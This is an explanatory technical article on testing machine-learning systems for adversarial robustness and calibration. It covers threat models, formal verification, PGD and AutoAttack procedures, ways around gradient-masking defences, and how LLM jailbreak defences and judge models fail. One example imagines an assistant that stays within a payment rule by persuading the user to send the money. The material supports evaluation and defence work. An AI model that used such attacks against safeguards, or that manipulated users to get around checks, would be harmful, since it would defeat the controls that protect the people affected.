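# Testing machine-learning systems for robustness and calibrated confidence

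## What robustness and calibration mean, and what counts as evidence for them

Machine learning makes software by fitting it to examples. Engineers choose a general form of program, usually a neural network (layers of simple arithmetic with up to billions of adjustable numbers), and a training procedure adjusts the numbers until the outputs match a large collection of examples. The resulting program may recognise road signs, steer a vehicle or answer questions in English. Nobody wrote down the rule it follows, so engineers cannot tell from reading the program how it will behave on inputs outside the collection, and they need to test it before people rely on it.

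A system is robust if it keeps giving the right answer when its input changes in ways that shouldn't matter, including changes an adversary picks. It is calibrated if its confidence in its answers matches how often they are right. These are claims of different logical form, and evidence for one is mostly useless as evidence for the other.

### From scores to probabilities

A classifier is a program that assigns an input to one of a fixed list of categories. Its last layer produces one number per category, called a score or logit. The softmax formula turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score, then dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

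Suppose a road-sign classifier gives a photograph the scores 4 for "stop", 2 for "yield" and 1 for "speed limit". The exponentials of these scores are 54.6, 7.39 and 2.72, and dividing each by their sum, 64.7, gives probabilities of 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. The prediction is "stop", the class with the highest score, and its confidence is 0.844. The margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. If the photograph does show a stop sign, the margin is 4 − 2 = 2. A positive margin means the prediction is correct.

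The softmax guarantees only that its outputs are positive and sum to one. Whether 84 percent of predictions with a score of 0.844 are correct depends on the model's training and on the photographs.

A language model does the same calculation at every step, but over a vocabulary of words and word fragments instead of the three signs. Multiplying the step probabilities gives a probability for a whole answer. A user can also ask the model how sure it is. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out that one of these two signals can be well calibrated while the other is badly calibrated, so anyone making a claim about a language model's confidence has to say which signal they mean.

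### Robustness is a claim about every input in a set

To state a robustness claim, one fixes an input and a perturbation set, the set of altered inputs over which the model must still behave correctly. For images a common choice is every image in which no pixel differs from the original by more than some amount ε, for instance 8 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. Li, Xie and Li (2020), in *SoK*, a survey of methods for proving robustness, put the condition as a minimisation. The classifier is robust at the input x₀ if

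min over all x within ε of x₀ of (score of the correct class − highest other score) > 0.

This means that even the worst image in the set has a positive margin. The claim is hard to establish because it covers every image. Even if each of the 784 pixels in a 28-by-28 image of a handwritten digit can only stay the same or move one step up or down, there are 3^784 possible images, or about 10^374. If the classifier gets a single one wrong, the claim is false.

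The claim is also local, covering only one photograph and its neighbours. Each photograph needs its own claim, so evaluators report the share of test inputs that pass. The claim also assumes that the right answer is the same for all these images, which is reasonable for a stop sign with slightly altered pixels. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, see no comparable bound on the inputs to language models, because a harmful answer is harmful whatever prompt produced it and an attacker may therefore type anything.

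### Calibration is a claim about frequencies

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the standard definition. A model is perfectly calibrated if, for every value p between 0 and 1,

P(the prediction is correct | its confidence is p) = p.

If a model is calibrated, we expect 80 out of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8 to be correct. Calibration is a property of a population of predictions, not of a single one, and a model may be calibrated on daylight photographs but badly calibrated at night. Calibration also differs from accuracy. As Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note, a model that always gives confidence 0.7 and is right 70 percent of the time is perfectly calibrated, although its confidence doesn't indicate which predictions are correct. Because confidence is continuous, no finite sample can give the exact probability of being correct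 at every confidence value. Evaluators instead group predictions of similar confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy. The usual summary is the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy over the groups.

A model can easily have one property and lack the other. Suppose a classifier labels 1,000 photographs from a city's traffic cameras, gives each label a confidence of 0.9, and gets 900 right. Its calibration on these photographs is perfect. But if each of those 900 has an almost identical altered copy that the classifier gets wrong, the classifier has no robustness. Its calibration on camera photographs is unchanged, because the altered copies are not camera photographs.

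For the opposite case, take a classifier that is robust on most of its test photographs and reasonably calibrated, and multiply all its scores by ten. The scores 4, 2 and 1 become 40, 20 and 10, and the confidence jumps from 0.844 to 0.999999998. The highest score is still the highest on every input, altered or not, so every fact about robustness survives, while the confidence has become absurd. (Engineers use the same operation in reverse as a repair: temperature scaling divides all scores by one fitted number. It can cure overconfidence, and it cannot make a single photograph more robust.)

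Robustness and calibration do not replace accuracy, because a useless program can have both. If 60 percent of signs are stop signs, a program that answers "stop" to every sign with confidence 0.6 is calibrated, and altering a stop sign never changes its answer, but the program cannot tell stop signs from other signs.

### Four kinds of evidence

A toy classifier shows how much the kinds of evidence for robustness differ in strength. It has two categories and takes 900 pixels as input, each with a value between 0 and 1. Its margin is a constant plus a weighted sum of the pixel values, where every weight is either +1/30 or −1/30. For one photograph, in which no pixel value is near 0 or 1, the margin is 2.

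**Proof.** An attacker who may change each pixel by up to ε lowers the margin most by moving every pixel by ε in the direction opposite to the sign of its weight. This lowers the margin by 900 × ε/30 = 30ε. For ε = 0.05 that is 1.5, so the margin never falls below 0.5. This calculation covers all of the infinitely many images the attacker could produce. Deep networks are not weighted sums, so programs called verifiers need much longer calculations to bound their margins, but the proof still shows that no failure exists for a particular network, photograph and set of allowed changes. It does not cover other photographs or a larger ε.

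Verifiers do not always reach a conclusion. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a yearly competition in which each task consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool may answer that the property holds, that it is violated, or "unknown". A correct verdict earns 10 points, an incorrect one loses 150, and "unknown" earns none. When a tool answers "unknown", some input may violate the property, or the tool's bounds may just be too loose to prove that it holds.

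Some certification procedures rely on random sampling and so have a small chance of error. Li and colleagues define their guarantee as follows: if the perturbation set contains a failure, the procedure withholds the certificate with at least a set probability, say 99.9 percent. The certificate still applies to every input in the set. The remaining chance of error, at most 0.1 percent, comes from the sampling and doesn't depend on how an attacker behaves. On 10,000 non-robust inputs, the procedure would issue at most ten false certificates on average. People accept this risk because probabilistic methods can handle larger problems. In Li and colleagues' survey, the methods with no chance of error reached Tiny ImageNet, a benchmark of small pictures, while the probabilistic ones reached full ImageNet photographs.

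**A statistical bound from random tests.** A tester draws inputs at random from a stated source, counts failures and calculates a range for the underlying failure rate. This does not guarantee that the system works on every input. The same method works for successes. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra on 87 open problems in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics. It solved 9, or 10.3 percent, with a 95 percent interval from 5.5 to 18.5 percent. Such an interval assumes independent draws, but Khaitan and colleagues note that some of the problems had similar proofs, so the real uncertainty is probably wider. The model also picked the problems itself, so the rate applies to problems it would pick.

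A bound of this kind can be correct while the robustness claim is false. Suppose ε in the toy example is 0.1. The worst image now has a margin of 2 − 3 = −1, so a failure exists. But if a tester moves each pixel up or down by 0.1 at random, the changes nearly cancel. The margin typically shifts by about 0.1, and a failure needs a shift of 2. The chance of drawing a failure is below 1 in 10^86, so a billion random trials would almost certainly find no failure.

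An attack, in the technical sense, calculates the direction in which the margin falls fastest and moves the input that way, rather than drawing inputs at random. On the toy classifier, it finds the failing image in one step. On a deep network, the search can get stuck or start with a poor strategy, so finding no failure shows only that this method, with this budget, found none. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences for language models, most of which had reported attack success near zero. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of them.

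So one counterexample refutes a robustness claim, but no number of failed attacks proves it. A counterexample is also easy to check. When two tools in the verification competition disagree, the organisers get the offending input from the tool that reports a violation and run the network on it. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra said of software in 1972 that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that testing every input is a proof if a program has finitely many, but 10^374 altered digits are far too many to test.

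Attacks and proofs work well together, as Li and colleagues observe, because attacks give an upper bound on the number of robust inputs and proofs give a lower bound. If an attack breaks 38 of 100 photographs and a verifier proves 55 others robust, the true number of robust photographs is between 55 and 62, with seven undecided.

Calibration lacks this asymmetry. A single wrong answer given with confidence 0.99 does not refute it, since a calibrated model should get one in a hundred such answers wrong. If only 70 of 100 predictions at confidence 0.8 are right, there is good reason to doubt that the model is calibrated, but this is not a refutation, because a calibrated model would get 70 or fewer right about one time in a hundred. A proof about the network's arithmetic alone cannot show that the model is calibrated, because how often its predictions are right also depends on the data it encounters.

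### Where the two problems came from

People were trying to evade spam filters and malware detectors long before deep learning, but research on evading them at the time of use had covered only linear classifiers and a few related ones. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2013) extended it to non-linear classifiers, including neural networks. The attack changed a sample by following the gradient of the classifier's score, within a limit on how far the sample could move. Biggio and colleagues tested it on handwritten digits and on detectors of malicious PDF files. They could add content to the PDFs but not remove it, yet according to the later survey *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018), adding fewer than ten keywords was enough to get a file past a linear detector.

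At the end of the same year, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, reported the effect in deep image classifiers and introduced the name "adversarial examples". They searched for the smallest change that would make a network put an image in a chosen wrong category. For every image they tried, on every network, they found a change that people could hardly see. In their experiments, random noise that made digits barely readable left accuracy at 51 percent, while directed changes about a sixteenth of that size reduced it to zero. Many of the altered images also fooled networks with a different design or different training data, so the fault was not due to one unlucky training run.

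The calibration problem was recognised later, and arose partly from changes that made networks more accurate. In 2005 researchers found that neural networks were well calibrated on two-way choices. Guo and colleagues compared a small network of an older design with a 110-layer one on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 categories. The older network's average confidence closely matched its accuracy. The deep network was more accurate, but its confidence was much higher than its accuracy, with an expected calibration error of 16.5 percent. They suggest, without claiming to have shown it, that once a network classifies nearly all its training pictures correctly, further training can still reduce the penalty being minimised by raising the network's confidence.

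Networks of that time tended to be overconfident, but *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found newer image classifiers underconfident on ordinary ImageNet photographs. Miscalibration persists. Before attempting the 87 open problems, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra estimated its chance of success at 61.7 percent on average, about six times the success rate that Khaitan and colleagues observed. Adversarial examples also still work. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) misled GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 and Grok 4.2 with images altered using techniques about a decade old.

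## Stating the property, the attacker and the operating conditions

Nobody can prove or refute the statement "the road-sign classifier should be robust" because it doesn't specify who might alter the photographs and by how much, which photographs matter, or how many failures are too many. The US Department of Defense (2025) says in its *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* that requirements should be testable both in principle and within a feasible test programme. A requirement to try every altered copy of a handwritten digit, for instance, would be testable only in principle.

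### The attacker

A threat model describes what attackers want, what they know, what they can change and what resources they have. *Test and Evaluation of Systems with Embedded Machine Learning Components*, by Smith, Martinez and colleagues, presents an eight-step test procedure in which testers define the threat model in the first step, before they look for weaknesses.

In its taxonomy of adversarial machine learning, AI 100-2, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) distinguishes attacks on predictive models that aim to make the service unavailable, to make its outputs wrong, or to extract private information about the model or its training data. Robustness claims are about wrong outputs, and they should specify whether any wrong output counts. A targeted attack on a stop sign must produce a particular wrong label, such as "speed limit", while an untargeted attack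 succeeds with any label except "stop". Untargeted attacks are easier, so a classifier may withstand targeted attacks and still fail untargeted ones.

According to NIST, an attacker may control the training data, their labels, the model's parameters, the source code or the inputs at the time of use, and may be able to query the model. This section assumes an attacker who controls inputs and perhaps sends queries. Poisoning the training data and stealing the model or its data are different threats that need their own tests.

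A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including its defences. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about it and can at most send inputs and read the outputs. A gray-box attacker has partial knowledge, and may know the network's design but not its parameters. NIST calls black-box attacks the most practical, and says the main reason to study white-box attacks is to test systems against the worst case.

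A black-box attacker is limited mainly by the number of queries they can make. According to NIST, recent techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to evade a classifier. A service that answers ten queries a second would answer 1,000 in under two minutes, so a robustness claim that holds only up to 100 queries gives little assurance.

The attacker's knowledge and budget matter a great deal when the evidence comes from attacks, but hardly at all when it comes from a proof, because a proof covers every image in the perturbation set. A proof does depend on the attacker's access, since it doesn't apply to a network whose parameters the attacker has changed.

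### The perturbation set

Most perturbation sets contain every input within some distance of the original. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1 and an attacker changes three of them by 0.01, −0.02 and 0.02. The L-infinity distance is the largest single change, here 0.02. The L2 distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes:

√(0.0001 + 0.0004 + 0.0004) = 0.03.

The inputs within a given distance form a "ball", although the L-infinity ball is really a box. The two shapes differ enormously when there are many pixels. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values. At a corner of the L-infinity ball of radius 8/255, every value has moved by the full 8/255, so the L2 distance from the original is

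√150,528 × 8/255 ≈ 388 × 0.0314 ≈ 12.2.

An L2 ball therefore needs a radius of 12.2 to contain the box, and a ball that large also contains images very different from the original. Turning a black 7-by-7-pixel patch white changes 147 values by 1, an L2 distance of √147 ≈ 12.1. The resulting image is inside the L2 ball, but its L-infinity distance is 1, about 32 times the limit. The largest L2 ball that fits inside the box has a radius of only 0.031, so a radius can't be interpreted unless its distance is also named.

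Sets of inputs can also come from physical changes. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark called MetaRoom, in which a classifier must keep the same label as a camera slides or turns. The movements are tiny, for example a hundredth of a millimetre or 0.00025 degrees. The specification records the lowest and highest value each pixel takes during the movement, so it also allows combinations of pixel values that no camera position would produce.

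### The required output, the conditions and the pass mark

A classifier is usually required to keep the correct label's score highest. The requirement is harder to choose for other systems. In the competition's object-detection benchmark, the network passes if at least one of its bounding boxes still finds the object with enough confidence, even if the network also reports objects that aren't there.

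Numerical tolerance is part of the property too. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that broke the specification by a small amount. Ladner and colleagues point out that one tool could then correctly prove the original property while another correctly refuted the loosened one. Since 2026, a counterexample's input must satisfy the specification exactly. If the output misses by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but its answer cannot overturn another tool's proof.

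The operating conditions determine which inputs the claim covers. Ladner and colleagues report on a network trained on German road signs that correctly classified 96.5 percent of German test signs, 88.2 percent of Belgian signs and 81.5 percent of Chinese signs, even though its developers had removed the foreign sign types that the German collection lacks. A requirement that specifies only "road signs" is therefore too loose. Smith and colleagues advise comparing the evaluation data with samples from the place of use. Cofer (2023), in slides on machine learning in aviation, treats inputs near the boundary of the operating conditions as robustness cases.

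The last choice is the pass mark, which should be set before the results are known. One of the 2026 benchmarks uses image classifiers whose developers had tried to verify each one on 10,000 test pictures. One network, with a limit of 2/255, had a certified accuracy of 60.3 percent, and the verifier ran out of time on another 14.3 percent of the pictures. If the pass mark is 65 percent, the verdict may depend on whether undecided pictures count as failures, and anyone who sets that rule after seeing the results can choose the verdict. The limit ε matters just as much. A network of another design had a certified accuracy of 66.0 percent at 2/255, while its counterpart trained for 8/255 had 35.5 percent.

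In a competition benchmark on power grids, the proposers adjusted the size of the changes and the permitted error based on whether a simple attack could easily find a failure. This method produces interesting contest problems but would be useless for acceptance testing.

A complete requirement for the road-sign classifier might read as follows. The test set is 1,000 daylight photographs drawn at random from the city's own cameras. The attacker knows the whole network, may change every pixel value by up to 8/255, and succeeds by causing any wrong label. A verifier must prove that the classifier is correct and robust on at least 600 of the photographs, and undecided ones count as failures. Unlike the original sentence, this requirement can turn out to be false.

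### A collision-avoidance network

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) examined a version in which 45 small networks, together under 3 megabytes, replace a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes. The previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation determine which network is used. Each network takes five inputs and scores five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score, so anyone who assumes the usual convention, that the highest score is chosen, will write the property backwards.

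Property 3 concerns an intruder straight ahead and approaching. It applies whenever all of the following hold:

- The distance to the intruder is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet.
- The direction to the intruder is between −0.06 and 0.06 radians, or within 3.4 degrees of straight ahead.
- The intruder's heading relative to the aircraft's own is at least 3.10 radians, where π would be exactly opposite.
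- The aircraft's own speed is at least 980 feet per second.
- The intruder's speed is at least 960 feet per second.

The property requires that "clear of conflict" not have the lowest score. In the competition's format, the specification describes a counterexample, which is a set of five numbers in these ranges for which "clear of conflict" does score lowest. If no such numbers exist, the property holds. Katz and colleagues proved the property for all 42 networks they applied it to.

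The set is a very small part of the operating conditions, with no attacker and no original input to perturb. Property 7, the widest of the ten, covers distances up to 60,760 feet, all directions and headings, and speeds up to 1,200 feet per second. Property 3 covers about one part in 40 million of that volume. It also applies very late, when the aircraft are closing at 1,940 feet per second or more and will meet in less than a second. Even a strong turn changes the heading by only 3 degrees per second. The property rules out an absurd advisory, but it does not guarantee that the aircraft will avoid each other.

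### A remaining-life predictor

Collins Aerospace contributed a benchmark in which networks estimate how much longer an aircraft component will last (Kirov and Rollini, 2024, *Benchmark*). The inputs are 400 to 800 values from sensor readings over a window of time, and the data record the wear of mechanical bearings.

For the robustness properties, a script picks a test input at random and lets 2 to 16 of its values vary by 5 to 40 percent, depending on the property. The other values stay fixed, so these properties don't cover a disturbance that affects every sensor at once.

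Because the output is a number, there is no label to preserve, and someone has to decide how far the estimate may move. Ducoffe (2024), in *Robustness Verification*, writes this with a lower limit l and an upper limit u. For every input z in the set, the network's output f(z) must satisfy

max(f(z) − u, l − f(z)) ≤ 0.

Suppose the limits are 90 and 110 hours. An estimate of 104 gives max(−6, −14) = −6, which is acceptable. An estimate of 113 gives 3, so it exceeds the upper limit by three hours.

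The monotonicity properties specify the direction in which the output may change, rather than a tolerance. They cover shifts of 5 to 20 percent from a given input. For a bearing, such a property could require that the predicted life not increase when the readings that indicate wear increase. This compares every shifted input with one fixed input. Comparing every possible pair requires a specification that applies the same network to two inputs, which the competition's older specification language, VNN-LIB 1.0, could not express. Version 2.0, released in 2026, allows more than one network in a property.

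A network that always answers "100 hours" would be robust, and it would also be monotone unless the property requires a strict decrease. The benchmark also contains "if-then" properties, which can catch such a network because they require the estimate to be in an expected range when the inputs are in given ranges.

### Rephrasings of a sentence

There is no obvious way to measure the distance between two sentences. Changing one letter can turn "now" into "not", while a complete rewording may preserve the meaning. The safeNLP benchmark, which Ladner and colleagues also describe, addresses this by using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model computes to represent sentences.

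The test sentences come from two collections, one about whether a chatbot discloses that it is a machine and one about medical queries. The designers altered characters and words, and had a language model rephrase whole sentences. They converted every variant into an embedding and, for each original sentence, drew the smallest box containing the embeddings of all its variants. The network under test has a single hidden layer of 128 units and classifies embeddings as "positive" or "negative". The property is that it classifies every point in the 30-dimensional box as positive. The competition used 1,080 of these specifications.

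Suppose that, in two of the 30 dimensions, three rephrasings have the coordinates (0.1, 0.8), (0.2, 0.5) and (0.3, 0.2). The smallest box containing them runs from 0.1 to 0.3 in the first dimension and from 0.2 to 0.8 in the second. It includes the corner (0.3, 0.8), although none of the rephrasings is near it. In 30 dimensions a box has about a billion corners, and twenty rephrasings can occupy at most twenty of them. A proof covers new rephrasings only if they fall inside the box.

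### How specifications go wrong

**The set omits realistic attacks.** NIST describes a study of a commercial phishing detector in which researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images rather than calculating tiny pixel changes. Even averaging each pixel with its two neighbours changes the pixels beside a black-and-white edge by a third of the scale, more than ten times 8/255. A proof of robustness to changes of up to 8/255 per pixel would have been correct but would not have covered these attacks. This fault usually shows up in use, when successful attacks fall outside the set, which is a reason to collect real attacks before writing the specification.

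Sometimes a gap in a property can be found by reading its definition. Headings in ACAS Xu run from −π to π, so an intruder with a heading of −3.12 radians is about 1.2 degrees from flying in exactly the opposite direction to the aircraft using the system. Property 3 requires a heading of at least 3.10, so it excludes this encounter but includes its mirror image at 3.12.

**The set includes inputs whose correct answer differs.** If ε is 0.5 on the scale from 0 to 1, a uniformly grey image is within ε of every photograph. The claim for a stop sign then requires the classifier to label the grey image "stop", and the claim for a yield sign requires it to label the same image "yield", so no classifier can satisfy both. Evaluators can check for this before testing by looking for test images with different labels that are no more than 2ε apart in L-infinity distance, since the claims for those images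 contradict each other. The problem is less obvious with the remaining-life predictor, where a wear reading that is 40 percent higher may be real wear, and an estimate that stayed within ten hours would then be wrong.

Where no such check applies, a fault in the requirement appears when people examine the counterexamples and judge the network's behaviour to be right. ACAS Xu's property 2 requires that "clear of conflict" never be the worst advisory when the intruder is distant and much slower. Katz and colleagues found violations in 35 of the 36 networks they tested. These later turned out to be acceptable, because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating the previous advisory. The verifier can't distinguish a bad requirement from a bad network, so it reported a violation of property 8 in the same way. In that case, however, the network's output differed from the lookup table, and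 the remedy was to retrain the network.

**The set includes points that match no real input.** A verifier may return a point in the safeNLP box that the network classifies as negative, but nobody can find a sentence with that embedding. NIST reports the same problem in network security, where methods borrowed from images produce traffic that breaks the rules real traffic must follow. This is the least harmful of the faults, because a proof over too large a set still covers the real inputs inside it. It still causes false alarms and makes good networks fail for irrelevant reasons. Testers can detect it by asking for a real sentence, file or photograph that matches each counterexample.

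### When the output has no agreed test

For language models, the required output is often the weakest part of the specification. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) contrasts the requirement that a model not produce "harmful" text with older work on images, where the attacker could change pixels by up to 8/255 and won by causing a misclassification. People disagree about what is harmful, and non-experts have trouble judging whether a set of bomb-making instructions would work.

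Evaluators often use another language model to judge whether an attack succeeded. Rando and colleagues list several ways this fails. Many such judges classify any answer that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even if the answer is harmless. An attack may fool the judge along with the model. A developer could also build the same judge into the defence and block whatever it flags, which would give a perfect score by definition.

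The fault shows up when two judges mark the same answers. If the limit is 20 harmful answers in 100, and one judge finds 12 while the other finds 27, the model passes with the first judge and fails with the second.

The attacker is also hard to define. Some threat models let the attacker retrain the model, which would make no sense for an image classifier, since anyone could retrain it to be wrong. An attacker can also get a model to produce harmful text by asking it to repeat text the attacker already has, and there is no agreed rule for excluding such cases. Companies update their models without notice, so it may be unclear which model a result applies to.

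Rando and colleagues mention an opposing view, that preventing harmful answers may be conceptually simpler than classifying images robustly. On this view, a forbidden behaviour is wrong in every context, whereas a classifier must give each label in the right context. This does simplify the requirement, but only once someone can recognise the behaviour. For research aimed at scientific understanding, they recommend narrower problems with formal definitions, though they warn that robustness to even small pixel changes remains unsolved after a decade.

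A developer might require, for example, that an assistant never send a payment to an account missing from the user's list. A program can check every payment, whatever prompt led to it. But the requirement covers only payments the assistant makes, so an assistant that persuades the user to send the money instead still passes.

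## Searching for failures by attack

The road-sign classifier passes only if a verifier proves it correct and robust on at least 600 of 1,000 photographs. Proofs are slow and sometimes never finish, but an attack can show early that the classifier fails. If an attack fools the classifier on 401 photographs, the classifier has failed and nobody needs to start the verifier. If the attack fools it on only 250, the verifier needs to check only the other 750.

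Attacks are also quick to run. *RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, documents a public ranking of robust image classifiers. In one of its examples, a classifier labels 46 of 50 small pictures correctly, and an attack fools it on 19 of those 46 in ten seconds.

A failed attack is weak evidence of robustness unless the attack was strong, and much of the work in testing by attack goes into making sure it was.

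### Projected gradient descent

The most popular white-box attack on image classifiers is projected gradient descent (PGD). It searches the perturbation set for an image with a high loss, which measures how badly the classifier does on that image. The usual loss is the cross-entropy, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the classifier assigns to the correct class. If the classifier assigns a probability of 0.844 to "stop sign" for an image of a stop sign, the loss is 0.17. If an altered copy lowers that probability to 0.3, the loss rises to 1.20.

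The gradient of the loss contains one number per pixel value, which gives the rate at which the loss rises as that value rises. For a limit on the largest single change, the update described by Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, is

x⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = P( x⁽ᵏ⁾ + η · sign(∇L(x⁽ᵏ⁾)) ).

Here x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the image after k steps, η is the step size, ∇L is the gradient of the loss and P is the projection, which moves an image outside the perturbation set back to the nearest allowed one. The attack runs as follows:

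1. Start from the original photograph or from a random image in the perturbation set.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image.
3. Move every pixel value by η, upwards if its gradient is positive and downwards if it is negative.
4. Return any value that has gone too far to the limit ε, or to the end of the pixel scale.
5. Stop if the label is now wrong. Otherwise go back to step 2, until the budget of steps runs out.

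For example, three pixels might have values of 128, 51 and 254 on a scale from 0 to 255, with gradients of 3.1, −0.4 and 0.02. The attack uses only the signs of the gradients, because each pixel has its own allowance and even a small gradient is worth exploiting. With ε = 8 and η = 2, the first step gives 130, 49 and 256, and the projection reduces the last value to 255. If the signs stay the same, the values after four steps are 136, 43 and 255. A fifth step would give 138, 41 and 257, which the projection would return to 136, 43 and 255.

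One large step was enough on the toy classifier with 900 pixels because the gradient's signs never change. In a deep network they change as the image changes, so the attack takes small steps and recomputes the gradient each time.

*Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) notes that robust accuracy originally meant accuracy under PGD with a fixed step size, and that the results depend heavily on the attack's settings. Croce and Hein show that step size matters and that running many steps does not guarantee a strong attack. When they ran PGD for 1,000 steps at seven different step sizes, the loss tended to level off below the value that a better-tuned attack reached.

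The cross-entropy loss can also make the attack fail. Multiplying all the scores by the same number leaves robustness unchanged, but if the scores 4, 2 and 1 become 400, 200 and 100, the probability of "yield" falls to about 10⁻⁸⁷. That is too small for the 32-bit numbers that networks commonly use, so the computer stores zero. The probability of "stop" becomes exactly 1 and the gradient exactly zero, so PGD has no direction in which to move.

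Croce and Hein attacked a published classifier with an ordinary accuracy of 81.3 percent on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour pictures in ten categories. Its robust accuracy was 79.7 percent under an attack using the cross-entropy loss, but 41.2 percent under a similar attack using a loss that does not depend on the scale of the classifier's scores.

### The four parts of AutoAttack

Croce and Hein combined four attacks into AutoAttack, which has no settings for the user to tune. A picture counts as a failure if any of the four attacks succeeds.

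- **APGD-CE** is PGD on the cross-entropy with an automatic step size, and guards against a badly chosen one. It starts with steps of 2ε. At set checkpoints it halves the step if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if progress has stalled, and continues from the best image so far.
- **APGD-DLR** guards against extreme scores. Its basic loss is minus the margin divided by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. For scores of 4, 2 and 1 this is −2/3, and for 400, 200 and 100 it is −200/300, which is the same. AutoAttack uses a variant that aims at nine wrong classes in turn.
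- **FAB** looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong label, instead of the highest loss within a fixed limit. It guards against cases where raising a loss is a poor way to find failures.
- **Square Attack** makes random changes and keeps those that help, for up to 5,000 queries. It uses no gradients at all, so it still works when they are useless.

The gradient attacks take 100 steps per run. For all but one of 49 published classifiers with no random component, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the developers had reported. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 of the classifiers and more than 30 points for eight.

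Any attack used alone can make a classifier look far more robust than it is. On one classifier, APGD-CE left a robust accuracy of 89.5 percent, while APGD-DLR reduced it to zero. On another, FAB caused no new errors, but Square Attack cut accuracy from 79.3 to 20.4 percent.

Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test, and results for the classifier on which FAB failed show why other tests should follow it. The classifier's developers had reported robust accuracy of 52.4 percent, which AutoAttack reduced to 18.5 percent. RobustBench now lists 7.4 percent, after evaluators restarted Square Attack 30 times.

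### Gradient masking

A classifier masks its gradients if they do not lead towards its existing failures. This is the main cause of false robustness. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes three ways this happens and a remedy for each.

Some defences contain an operation with no useful gradient. Suppose a program rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 16 before classifying the image. A tiny change to a pixel usually has no effect on the rounded value, so the gradient is zero, although a change of 8 can move the value to the next multiple. The attacker can run the real defence forwards but compute the gradient as if rounding left its input unchanged. Rounding changes the input only slightly, so this gives an approximate gradient, which is often enough.

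Other defences add random changes to the image so that the gradient points somewhere different on every run, but attackers can average the gradient over many runs. A third group passes the image through a long chain of calculations. If each of 100 stages halves the gradient, only about 10⁻³⁰ of it remains. Attackers can sometimes avoid these calculations by searching only among images that the chain would leave unchanged.

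Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences against white-box attacks accepted at ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference. Seven relied on masked gradients. Their new attacks defeated six of these seven completely and one partly, within the limits that each defence's developers had set. One defence that held up was adversarial training, in which developers run PGD during training and teach the classifier to label the altered images correctly. It kept 47 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10, in line with what its developers had reported.

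Masking can also arise by accident. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) describes networks for reading ballot marks that became so confident during training that rounding in the computer's arithmetic reduced their computed gradients to zero. A modified version of the DLR loss avoided this problem.

### Checking that the attack is strong

Evaluators can detect many weak attacks by looking for results that ought to be impossible.

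More steps should not make an attack less effective. If one step makes the model misclassify more images than a hundred steps do, the longer search is probably getting stuck. *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021) includes this among its checks.

A larger ε should also make an attack more successful, and an attack with no limit should always succeed, because it could turn the stop sign into a photograph of a yield sign. If an unlimited attack fools the network on only 80 percent of the pictures, it has missed failures in the other 20 percent. On one of the ballot-reading networks, raising ε sometimes made the attack less successful.

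White-box attacks should do at least as well as black-box ones, since an attacker with full access can always ignore that access. The classifier on which APGD-CE left 89.5 percent accuracy fails this check, because Square Attack left only 35.8 percent without using gradients. Another warning sign is when random sampling finds failures that a gradient attack misses. *Auto-ART* (2026) describes software that screens a classifier for such signs before the main attack.

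An attack can pass these checks and still be weak. A more direct test is to plant failures and see whether the attack finds them. The evaluator replaces the classifier's last layer with one trained so that every picture has a nearby copy that the classifier labels differently, then runs the same attack. If the attack fails to find such a copy for any picture, it has a weakness.

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, used this test on a defence that classifies several noisy copies of a picture at different resolutions and combines the results from several layers. The defence had scored 61.8 percent robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 against AutoAttack. The original attack code found the planted failures in only 60 percent of cases.

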